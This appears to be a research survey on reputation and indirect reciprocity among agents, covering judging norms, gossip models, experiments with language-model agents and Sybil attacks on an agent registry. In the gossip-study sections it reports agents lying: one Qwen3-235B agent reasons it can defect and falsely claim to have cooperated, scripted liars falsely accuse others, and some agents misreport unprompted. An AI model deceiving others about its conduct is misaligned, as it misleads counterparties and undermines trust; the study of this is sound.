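Suppose A and B both follow Stern Judging and at first rate everyone as good. Agent Y then sends a careful summary to another agent, and A mistakes it for junk.

| Event | A's judgement | B's judgement |
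|---|---|---|
| Y helps a good agent, but A sees a defection | Y is bad | Y is good |
| A refuses Y | The refusal was justified | A refused a good agent, so A is bad |
| B refuses A | B refused a good agent, so B is bad | The refusal was justified |

A and B now rate each other bad, although neither has broken the rule. Each observer will side with A or B depending on how it already rated Y and A.

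Stern Judging can't repair disagreements between observers. If two observers disagree about an agent, they'll also disagree about anyone that deals with it, because one approves of helping it and the other approves of refusing. In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, Uchida and Sasaki (2013) found that these mismatches spread until agents rate one another at random, as good half the time. Simple Standing does better because both observers approve if the agent helps, whatever they think of the recipient.

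Murase and Hilbe prove that if opinions are statistically independent, no judging rule based on the action and the recipient's reputation can make discriminating the uniquely best strategy. An agent then cannot infer from its own opinion of a partner what observers think of that partner, so acting on that opinion does not protect its reputation. It does at least as well by always cooperating or always defecting.

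### The leading eight with private ratings

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated 50 players who each kept their own ratings. Each player observed 90% of the other players' interactions and misread 5% of those. In each simulation, one of the leading eight strategies competed with always cooperating and always defecting, and b was five times c. The table also includes results from a later study that replaced the good and bad ratings with graded scores.

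| Rule | Time in use, good or bad ratings | Time in use, graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | over 80% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 89.1% | over 80% |
| L3 to L6, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging | under 1% each | low |
| L7, Staying | 24.4% | over 80% |
| L8, Judging | 50.0%, with no cooperation | almost 70% |

When ratings could only be good or bad, players following L8 ended up rating everyone bad. Even Consistent Standing rarely produced an average cooperation rate above 65%, because its followers often misjudged one another.

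Another weakness of L3 to L6 is that they give a good rating to a bad agent that refuses another bad agent, so defectors can improve their reputations by refusing each other. When a third of the players always defected, players following these rules rated 31% to 50% of the defectors good, depending on the rule.

Simple Standing can do better under other conditions. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a proof that it can be stable with private ratings, whereas Stern Judging cannot. But the range of b that allows this is narrow. According to Murase and Hilbe, b must be less than twice c if everyone observes every interaction and errors are rare. When an agent rates a partner bad, another observer is about as likely to disagree as to agree. Helping that partner therefore protects the agent's reputation about half the time. If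 b/2 exceeds c, this makes helping worthwhile and gives unconditional cooperators the advantage. In the 2018 simulations, b was well outside the stable range.

### Graded scores

One remedy is to make a reputation less sensitive to a single observation. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each player gives every other player a score from −5 to +5. The score rises by one after an action that is good under the rule and falls by one after a bad action. A player counts as good if its score is zero or higher, so one misreading lowers a perfect score to 4 without changing anyone's behaviour.

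With L1, L2 and L7, cooperation reached almost 90%, and it stayed above 80% when players misread 10% of actions. L3 to L6 still failed because they reward defectors for refusing to help each other. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a successful rule must also avoid rewarding defectors in this way, a requirement that only four of the leading eight meet.

Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of reputation levels, so a finer scale is not always better. An agent with a score of 5 still counts as good after five bad judgements, and others will keep helping it until the sixth. Moving from two levels to three cut the share of time Consistent Standing was in use from 89% to 46%.

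### Sharing opinions

Agents can also reduce disagreement by talking. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models agents that judge one another separately and then gossip in random pairs. In each exchange, one agent adopts its partner's opinion of a third agent.

Murase and Hilbe give a formula for how much gossip is needed to make Stern Judging stable. Among n agents, with b = 3c and 2% errors, an agent must replace its opinion of every other agent about n/10 times after each round of observation. The table shows what their equations imply for 100 agents.

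| Replacements of each opinion per round | Cooperation if everyone follows Stern Judging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, unstable |
| 10 | 61%, barely stable |
| 25 | 78% |
| 50 | 94% |
| One shared record | 98% |

Random copying reaches agreement slowly because an agent is as likely to copy a mistaken opinion as to have its own mistake corrected. The number of replacements needed therefore grows with the population. Among 2,001 agents, stability would require nearly 200 replacements of each opinion, or about 800 million messages per round. If everyone copied from one source, 4 million messages would be enough. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions could limit the size of human groups, which would be another explanation for Dunbar's number, one that does not depend on how many partners a person can remember.

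*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) tested gossip among 15 learning agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of five, with the groups changing every round. Without reputations, the agents learned to defect. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however widely they shared opinions. But each agent's reputation was added to its reward. A lasting good reputation was worth up to 2 points more per round than a lasting bad one, while defecting gained only 1 point. The experiment therefore did not test whether other agents' responses alone would make cooperation worthwhile.

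How widely agents shared opinions mattered more in a second game, where ten agents gathered apples that stopped regrowing if they picked an area bare. Harvests were largest when agents shared opinions with everyone, but they were also divided less equally. This may be because agents could temporarily remove one another from the game, and everyone targeted those with bad reputations. Sharing only with neighbours kept most of the gains without the added inequality. Both games assumed that agents reported their opinions truthfully.

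### Looking twice

Michel-Mata and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require agents to communicate. An observer looks at two of an agent's actions and rates the agent good if at least one looks good. Suppose errors make 4% of a cooperator's actions look bad. An observer that checks one action wrongly rates the cooperator bad 4% of the time, while one that checks two under this rule does so only 0.16% of the time. Requiring both actions to look good raises the error rate to almost 8%, so a second look helps only if observers tolerate one bad action.

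In the model, when b was five times c and error rates were 2%, tolerant observers could maintain cooperation above 99.8% under either image scoring or Stern Judging. But under Stern Judging, a few tolerant observers could not displace a population of defectors.

Tolerance also lets an agent gain by defecting occasionally. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, observers use image scoring, and an agent defects at random in one interaction out of six. An observer who sees two of its actions will see two defections only one time in 36, so the agent still receives help 35 times in 36. It averages 35/36 × 3 − 5/6, or about 2.08, compared with 2 for an agent that always cooperates. Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that such occasional defectors can invade a population in which everyone is equally tolerant. A mixture of tolerant and strict observers can keep them out.

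When the number of observations could evolve, players usually settled on the smallest number available above one, even though information was free. Better-informed players gave more good ratings, which let less-informed players defect occasionally without losing their reputations. More information can therefore make judgements more accurate but put the agents who use it at a disadvantage.

### Judging behaviour in groups

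Agents often work in groups that may include both good and bad members. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three in which each player could contribute 1 unit to a shared pot. The pot grew by a factor of R, and all three divided it equally. They checked all 262,144 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting, assuming that everyone had the same ratings and that each type of error occurred 2% of the time.

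At R = 2, 656 cooperative combinations were stable. The 128 that performed best all followed the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player contributes if both of the others are good, and a good player withholds its contribution if exactly one is bad. At R = 1.1, only these 128 were stable. With two players instead of three, the same principle gives the leading eight.

When defectors are rare, a defector is nearly always grouped with two good players. Those two must keep it from gaining, even if that means they stop helping each other, which may seem harsh. Groups with two bad players are too rare to matter much, and the successful rules treat them differently.

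The principle also held in groups of four. If it applied to larger groups too, errors would be more disruptive there. With 5% of agents wrongly rated bad, a player would have at least one such partner about 10% of the time in a group of three and 37% of the time in a group of ten.

Twelve of the 128 combinations also had a tipping point. If too few players had good reputations, almost everyone ended up with a bad one, because bad players could redeem themselves only in groups with enough good players. This happened when observers were much more likely to mistake good conduct for bad than the reverse. A reputation system for groups may therefore need to let agents recover without relying on meeting good partners.

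### Language models as judges

Wei and colleagues also gave two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reputations of players in groups of three and asked them to judge whether an action was acceptable, 50 times for each case. They called the actions X and Y to avoid the associations of words like "cooperate". With only a description of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much like image scoring.

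The researchers then tried guiding the models with two prompts. One summarised what the leading eight have in common, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Both made the models approve of withholding more often, especially when the other two players were bad. But when exactly one was bad, the models still approved only in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation from free riders. Such judges would also be unfair to agents that punish cheats, because those agents would get a bad rating for a justified refusal.

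The researchers asked the models only whether an action was acceptable, and a model might consider an action unacceptable without thinking that the agent should lose its good reputation. Repeating a question 50 times with the randomness setting at zero also provides less evidence than asking 50 varied questions. The tests date from late 2025, and newer models may judge differently.

An agent can learn to behave well under a rule without applying the rule itself. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) placed one learning agent in populations that used versions of Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Standard learning methods settled on the same action towards everyone, because the consequences of an action reached the agent only after passing through many other agents. A method that modelled how the other agents would respond learned to treat them differently and achieved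 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. The population's rule was fixed in advance, so the experiment shows that an agent can adapt to a working reputation system, but not that agents would create one.

### What richer judgements require

Under image scoring, an observer needs to know only what an agent did. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, it must also know the reputation of the agent's partner in that interaction. Some of the leading eight rules also require the agent's own previous reputation. An agent that keeps its own ratings must therefore track many agents it will never deal with in order to judge its counterparties.

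Graded scores need little extra storage. A score from −5 to +5 fits in four bits, so scores for 2,000 other agents take up 1,000 bytes, compared with 250 for one-bit scores. Communication is a greater burden, because agents may have to exchange opinions repeatedly to stay in agreement.

A developer could instead keep a shared log of interactions and let agents work out a reputation when they need it. How far back they must look depends on the rule they use to judge each other. Under Simple Standing, if X's last action was to help, X is good and the search ends. If X refused to help Y, the agent judging X must check what Y had done before that, and so on. If 90% of actions are cooperative, the agent reads about 1.1 entries on average. Under Stern Judging, every judgment of X depends on the reputation of the agent X helped or refused, so the search continues to the beginning of the log unless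 it reaches a saved rating.

Simple Standing is also stable when all agents share the same ratings, without the limit on b that applies when ratings are private. A shared log could therefore support cooperation with a simple rule and few lookups. But an incorrect entry, whether accidental or deliberate, would mislead every agent that relied on it.

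## Experiments with language-model agents

A shared log supports cooperation only if agents act sensibly on its contents. Models of reputation assume that they do, and experiments with language-model agents can test this assumption. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed partner in some runs and, in others, a new partner each round whose past moves they could see. The two setups allow direct and indirect reciprocity to be compared in the same games.

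### Fixed partners and changing partners

The researchers used the same four games as *The Memory Curse*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, b is twice c. They count six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it. They told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

The researchers also told the agents that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. They actually ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores. Agents with a fixed partner saw their last three rounds together. Agents with changing partners saw either a simple history of the new partner's recent rounds or a detailed one, which a rule like Simple Standing needs. The detailed history also covered what that partner's earlier partners had done, and their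 partners before them, within the same three rounds.

The table converts average points to a scale on which 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| Game | Single meeting | Fixed partner | Changing partners, simple history | Changing partners, detailed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public Goods Game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
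| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Agents did better with a fixed partner in every game. Reputation looks most successful in the Trust Game, where the score measures how often first players invested but not whether second players shared. In this game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the proceeds. Once the first player invests, the two earn 20 points in total, however the second player divides them. A score of 0.67 therefore means that first players invested about two thirds of the time.

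In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the score is the share of cooperative moves, the researchers also varied the history length from two to four rounds and the chance of another round from 70% to 90%. The highest score with changing partners was 0.54, still well below the lowest score with a fixed partner, 0.77.

### Why reputation did worse

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with either kind of reciprocity, given enough history and a high enough chance of another round. Their settings meet these conditions comfortably. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 point immediately. If its next three partners respond by defecting, it loses 1 point in each of those rounds that takes place, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the proof does not show which of the two a group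 of agents will reach.

In the first round with changing partners, when no agent had a history, the models other than Gemini already defected 50% to 100% of the time in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Weak incentives cannot explain this defection. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by undercutting a partner that claims 5, but loses 3 points per round if everyone then claims 2. That potential loss is three times as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the reputation scores were close to zero.

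Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so an agent could not improve on a blank record by cooperating. Some of this caution may reflect the agents' own experience, since many of them had already met defectors.

In the Public Goods Game, detailed histories did not protect agents that contributed from agents that did not. Given these histories, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.95 points per round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.15. With fixed partners, both averaged about 1.16.

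The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. Uncertainty about other players' intentions came up in 58% of decisions with changing partners, more than in any other condition. Arguments about returning good or bad treatment appeared occasionally with fixed partners but not with changing ones. These results are only suggestive, because GPT-5.2 was also one of the players and a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its choices.

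The worse results with detailed histories are harder to explain, because these histories contain everything in the simple ones plus the information needed to excuse a justified refusal. The models may have struggled to follow the branching list, in which each past partner has a history of its own. Or they may have judged moves much as image scoring does, like the models tested by Wei and colleagues, in which case a longer list would mainly have given them more defections to notice.

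Another odd result may come from the scoring. With simple histories in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70% to 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%, although a longer expected game should increase cooperation. The first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance is 70%, and little more than 10% when it is 90%. If cooperation fades after the first round, the score will be higher at 70% even if the agents behave the same way in every setting.

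Simpler learning agents have also had difficulty starting to cooperate. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which agents with public reputation labels learned to cooperate only if some of their companions had fixed strategies or the agents received an extra reward.

With fixed partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the researchers simulated selection, with higher-scoring models gradually displacing the rest. They could not run this simulation for reputation because it requires separate results for each pairing of models, which agents with changing partners do not produce. We don't know whether scores would have risen similarly with reputation.

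Fixed partners also had conditions that suit direct reciprocity, since they met again with probability 0.8 and cooperation requires only 0.5 when b = 2c. An agent in a large market often cannot choose to meet the same partner again, so the relevant comparison for it is between strangers with a visible history, who scored 0.23 to 0.32, and strangers without one, who scored 0.07. Reputation helped, but far less than theory allows.

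### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues also tested two arrangements that work in a single meeting, without any record of the past. One is a mediator, a program that moves for any agent that delegates to it, using a rule everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule could be to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns 1. If the other agent defects independently, the mediator also defects, so delegating is no worse than defecting.

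A contract attaches payments to moves. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is therefore the better move whatever the other agent does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it. The average score was 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, and both rose to about 1 after selection. The agents' designs were often good. In the Public Goods Game, for example, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any other move, whatever the other agents did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which is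 one reason contracts scored higher before selection.

Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. In the Public Goods Game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points per round under contracts, less than it would have earned if every player had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Both figures varied widely between runs.

In these experiments, the software tracked every move and collected every payment. For the two agents that exchange research summaries, someone would have to judge whether a summary was careful before enforcing a payment. A mediator could hold both summaries and release them together, but it could not ensure that they were careful unless it wrote them itself. Enforced payments and mediators therefore remove the need for memory and repeat meetings, but, like reputation, they still need someone to check what was delivered.

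### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

The gossip study, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, reached a more favourable result for reputation. It tested the ALIGN framework, in which agents comment publicly on how others treated them. In the main experiment, nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each run had 36 meetings, one for every possible pair, so no agent could repay a partner directly. At each meeting, one agent decided whether to give, and every agent made four such decisions per run.

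After each meeting, the recipient wrote a comment in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Agents read the full log of comments before deciding whether to give. The instructions described the agents as self-interested and far-sighted, and said the game would continue indefinitely, with each round worth 1% less than the last. All nine agents in a run used the same model.

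The researchers compared this arrangement with no gossip and with a signal of 0 or 1 in place of a comment. They tested the signal both without an agreed meaning and with all agents knowing that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were cooperative, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Written comments |
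|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0 | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 20 | 99 | 98 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 10 | 81 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 3 | 56 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 19 | 36 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 26 | 47 | 60 |
| Average | 6 | 43 | 77 | 86 |

Six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip, and all of them cooperated at least 60% of the time with written comments. The study concludes that binary signals cannot fully replace comments. The evidence for this is weak, because results for the four models that benefited most from comments varied a lot between runs. Agreement on what a signal means made a much larger difference. With it, a single bit per meeting provided most of the benefit of a written comment.

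Some models responded to incentives. A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a game with a known last round. When the researchers told agents how many rounds the game would last, the reasoning models cooperated at most 2% of the time, even with gossip, while GPT-4o Mini still cooperated 96% of the time. The researchers also varied how much agents should value each round relative to the one before. They calculated that cooperation can last if this relative value is at least c/b, which was 20%. When it was raised from 10% to 50%, cooperation rose from 0% to 80% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and from 1% to 97% for o4-mini.

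GPT-4o Mini cooperated every time at both settings, so its high score with gossip is poor evidence that reputation works. Kimi-K2 cooperated 52% of the time at the lower setting, where it should not have cooperated at all.

A simulated market gave similar results. Six sellers chose to supply good or poor products, and buyers posted reviews. With reviews, the share of good products rose from 11% to 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and from 26% to 99% for Kimi-K2. The share barely changed for o4-mini, whose sellers already supplied good products 82% of the time without reviews.

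### Persistent defectors and liars

The researchers then added an agent to the donation game that always defected and never commented. The others cooperated with it less and less as its recipients reported what it had done. Its first partners had no warning, but it could exploit each agent only once because no pair met twice.

In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars. Ordinary agents could compare the accusations with their own experience and with other comments. Two liars in a small group also write only a small share of the comments, so the test does not show what would happen with more liars.

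Cooperation fell more when the giver could publish its own account of what it had done alongside the recipient's comment. It dropped from 94% to 15% with LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero with Qwen3-235B. One Qwen3-235B agent reasoned that it could defect in the first round and claim to have cooperated, because others would not know which account to believe. The other five models still cooperated at least 71% of the time. Gossip was therefore robust to false self-reports with only some models, though the study describes it as robust.

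Agents also made false reports without any instruction to deceive. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a defector for cooperating, and one Qwen3-235B agent condemned a cooperator for defecting.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Reputation scored 0.23 to 0.32 in *CoopEval*, whereas agents that gossiped in the donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* cooperated 60% to 100% of the time. Much of this gap comes from comparing different games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both agents moved at the same time, as in *CoopEval*. Cooperation with gossip in that Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 17% to 100% and averaged 65%.

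The prompts in that test included hints on strategic reasoning, such as checking whether one deviation would raise the agent's total payoff. Without these hints, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 56%, compared with 36% to 41% in *CoopEval*. Cooperation was also more rewarding in the gossip study, where b was five times c instead of twice c. The hints made little difference in the donation game, where cooperation averaged 86% with them and 83% without.

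The longer horizon in the gossip study should also have helped cooperation, but it probably does not explain much. The two models that responded most clearly to incentives still cooperated at least 80% of the time when each round was worth half as much as the last. In *CoopEval*, a higher chance of another round did not raise cooperation under reputation.

The form of the information is a more likely cause. *CoopEval* gave agents a list of moves and left each agent to decide which moves were good. In the gossip study, comments both described an action and judged it. In the test with binary signals, average cooperation rose from 43% to 77% when agents knew what the signals meant, which suggests that this difference matters. An agent has little reason to build a good record if it cannot predict how others will judge that record.

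The mix of models may matter for the same reason. Nine copies of one model are likely to interpret a comment alike, and if one copy concludes that its reputation is worth protecting, the others probably will too. In *CoopEval*, agents faced models that reasoned differently. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes randomised its move to "stay unpredictable", even after recognising that another move was better. A market where companies run different agents would look more like *CoopEval*. Running the gossip protocol with mixed models would show how much its success depends on agents reasoning alike.

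In the gossip study's donation game, agents never met the same partner twice, so those without gossip had no use for their memories. The game is good evidence that third-party reports can help when direct reciprocity is impossible, but it cannot show whether reputation works better than direct reciprocity. *CoopEval* compared the two, and agents with fixed partners did better.

### Earlier work and smaller models

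Before either of these studies, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested reputation among language-model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using a donation game played over successive generations. According to Tewolde and colleagues, each model played only with copies of itself, and agents saw what their partner had done in the last round, along with similar information about earlier partners. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports that cooperation could develop across generations but depended on favourable starting conditions. The donation game had a fixed number of rounds, so selfish agents that reasoned perfectly would never have cooperated. Any cooperation must have come from the models' habits or from their failure to reason ahead to the final round.

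Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested both kinds of reciprocity in small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. For direct reciprocity, each model played 30-round matches against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative. They measured how much each model adjusted its cooperation to the opponent and how much less it cooperated after being cheated. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with opponents that exploited them. Reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains, but several became more reciprocal after a brief reminder to maximise their total over all rounds.

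This reminder had an effect similar to that of the training on forward-looking arguments in *The Memory Curse*, but required no training. This result suggests that at least some of these models could reciprocate but did not consider later rounds unless prompted.

To test indirect reciprocity, Jung and colleagues paired each model with strangers for a single round. They varied the stranger's public score and, separately, whether future opponents would see the model's choice. The second test is more informative about incentives, because in a single round that nobody else will see, a selfish agent earns most by defecting, even against a stranger with an excellent reputation. A model that ignores the stranger's score may therefore be reasoning correctly. The tests of direct and indirect reciprocity also differed too much to show which kind supports more cooperation.

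All the models in *CoopEval*, the gossip study and *SODE* date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. OpenAI, for instance, has moved from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. Newer models won't necessarily cooperate more. In the gossip study, the reasoning models were better than GPT-4o Mini at detecting when cooperation would not benefit them. Stronger models may make good reputation systems work better but also be quicker to exploit bad ones.

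### Many partners and limited memory

None of these experiments tested the central claim about memory, that an agent can no longer sustain direct reciprocity when it has more partners than it can keep records of. Testing it would require varying both the number of partners and the number the agent can keep records of in the same experiment. The table shows what the experiments on repeated play and gossip used instead.

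| Experiment | Other agents each agent dealt with | Record available |
|---|---|---|
| *The Memory Curse* | 1 or 2 | Up to 80 rounds |
| *CoopEval*, fixed partners | 1 or 2 | 2 to 4 rounds |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, donation game | 8 | Own history and all public comments |
| *SODE*, group test | 4 | Current match and anonymous totals from earlier ones |

In the first three rows, the software stored the records and put the relevant ones in the prompt, so no agent had to find a record among hundreds or decide which to discard. The *SODE* group test, by contrast, hid partners' identities, so agents could not carry a record of anyone from one match to the next.

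The gossip protocol would also need changes to work with many agents. A log of 36 comments, each under 150 words, fits easily into a prompt. In the earlier example of a market with 2,001 agents and about 100,000 interactions, a log with comments of that length could reach 15 million words. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* proposes storing the comments in a database outside the model and retrieving only those about the current partner, looked up by identifier. The study did not test this version.

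Researchers could test the memory limit using the formula derived earlier, n − 1 ≤ mδb/c. Suppose agents have room for ten records, b is three times c, and partners nearly always meet again. If agents treat forgotten partners as newcomers, the formula predicts that cooperation can last with 20 partners but not with 60. Researchers would need to keep the number of meetings per pair the same in both groups, so that rarer meetings could not explain a difference. They would also need to include agents that look for chances to cheat, because habitual cooperators could forget everyone and still cooperate. Repeating the test with a full database would show whether the additional records restored cooperation.

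## False identities and false reports in agent reputation systems

In the experiments with gossiping agents, the researchers fixed the number of participants and each agent kept one name, so the two colluding liars could spread false reports under only two names. On the open internet, one party can create thousands of agents, present them as independent, have them praise one another, and abandon any that gets a bad reputation. Security researchers call these Sybil identities.

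### Names that agents can throw away

Suppose everyone in a market cooperates with newcomers and refuses to help agents with bad reputations. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that keeps its name and cooperates earns 2 per interaction. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name after each interaction earns 3. Reputations give such an agent no reason to cooperate, however accurate they are.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. For example, a newcomer might have to cooperate in its first interaction while its established partner defects. An agent that cheats as soon as it has a good name, then starts again under a new one, would alternate between −1 and 3 and average 1 per interaction. If it kept its name and continued to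 cooperate, it would earn 2 per interaction after the first. The unproductive first round in the partner-choice model of Graser and colleagues works in a similar way, but an agent goes through it with every new partner, rather than once per name as with shared reputations.

Honest newcomers also lose the 3 units each would have received in its first interaction. This loss is small for an agent that stays for 100 interactions and could have earned 200 units, but an agent that stays for five loses 3 of a possible 10. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one, so the loss is unavoidable as long as new names are free.

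A market could instead charge agents for names or have each agent commit to a single name. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides, lists both remedies. In the example, a fee of 1 unit would cancel what an agent gains by cheating and renaming itself. A fixed fee works less well when deals vary in size, because a fee high enough to deter cheating on a $1,000 job would keep out agents that trade in cents.

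### When a good reputation is worth more spent than kept

Many sellers would also lose business by starting again, because customers prefer an established name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that weighs this loss against what it could steal. Let v be the value of the business it handles in each period, f the share it earns as a fee, and θ the share it could steal. Restarting under a new name costs κ, and the new name attracts business worth v₀. The agent gives each period β times the weight of the one before. If reputations change very slowly and the agent posts no deposit, cheating pays when

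(θ − f)v > κ + βf(v − v₀)/(1 − β).

The left side is what the agent gains immediately by stealing instead of collecting its fee. The right side is the cost of restarting plus the future fees the agent gives up.

In the paper's baseline, scaled so that a well-established agent handles $100 per period, the agent can earn a $6 fee or steal $70, so cheating gains it an extra $64. Restarting costs $5, and a new name attracts $1 of business. If β is 0.9, a cheating agent loses $53.46 in future fees, or $58.46 with the cost of restarting. This is less than the $64 gain, so it cheats. If β is 0.95, the total loss would be $117.86, so it stays honest.

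This calculation assumes business under the new name never grows. If it returned to the full $100 per period within 14 periods, even the more patient agent would do better to cheat. Invented reviews could speed up that recovery, which is one way false reports make disposable names more dangerous.

A better reputation does not always make an agent safer to deal with. At β = 0.9, an agent that handles $40 per period would lose more than it gained by cheating, but above about $45 it would gain more than it lost. Its future fees grow with its business, but the amount it can steal grows faster. In the $100 example, a $10 deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats would make it honest again by reducing the gain to $54, but someone must decide whether it cheated. Gatta and colleagues also find that deposits can lower the quality of honest agents' work, because tying up money makes additional business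 less profitable.

### Relying on one's own records

Direct reciprocity doesn't protect against renaming either. A Tit-for-Tat agent cooperates with strangers, so a partner that returns under a new name after each defection gains 3 units each time, while the agent loses 1. Even a perfect database doesn't help, because it has no entry under the new name.

However, invented reviews have no effect on an agent that relies only on its own records. A cheater can exploit such an agent once under each new name before it stops cooperating with that name, but the agent can limit the loss by keeping first deals small. An agent that trusts reviews might give a stranger a large job because of an invented history. The reputation thresholds derived earlier allow for honest observation errors, which occur at random, but a liar can choose which agents to misreport and how often.

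### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent in its Identity Registry, which gives the agent a number and a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores each piece of feedback as a number with two optional labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". Any account can rate any agent that it does not own or operate. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but the registry neither requires nor checks it.

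Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and found 173,473 registrations. A planned third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
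| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

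Most registrations were placeholders. The paper's abstract says that 3% to 15% had a live service, but the paper counted any registration with a valid file that declared one. Some of those services may not have worked, so the share of usable agents could be lower.

The ratings were hard to interpret because reviewers used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, average scores on the two chains were not significantly correlated.

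### How the researchers identified false reviewers

A new blockchain account needs money for transaction fees, and the first payment into it leaves a public record. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments to their source and flagged reviewers whose accounts shared a source, including accounts on different blockchains.

This method can flag innocent reviewers. Strangers who fund their accounts from the same cryptocurrency exchange may appear to share a source, and the paper describes no step for excluding exchanges. The method can also miss coordinated groups because it ignores first payments from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

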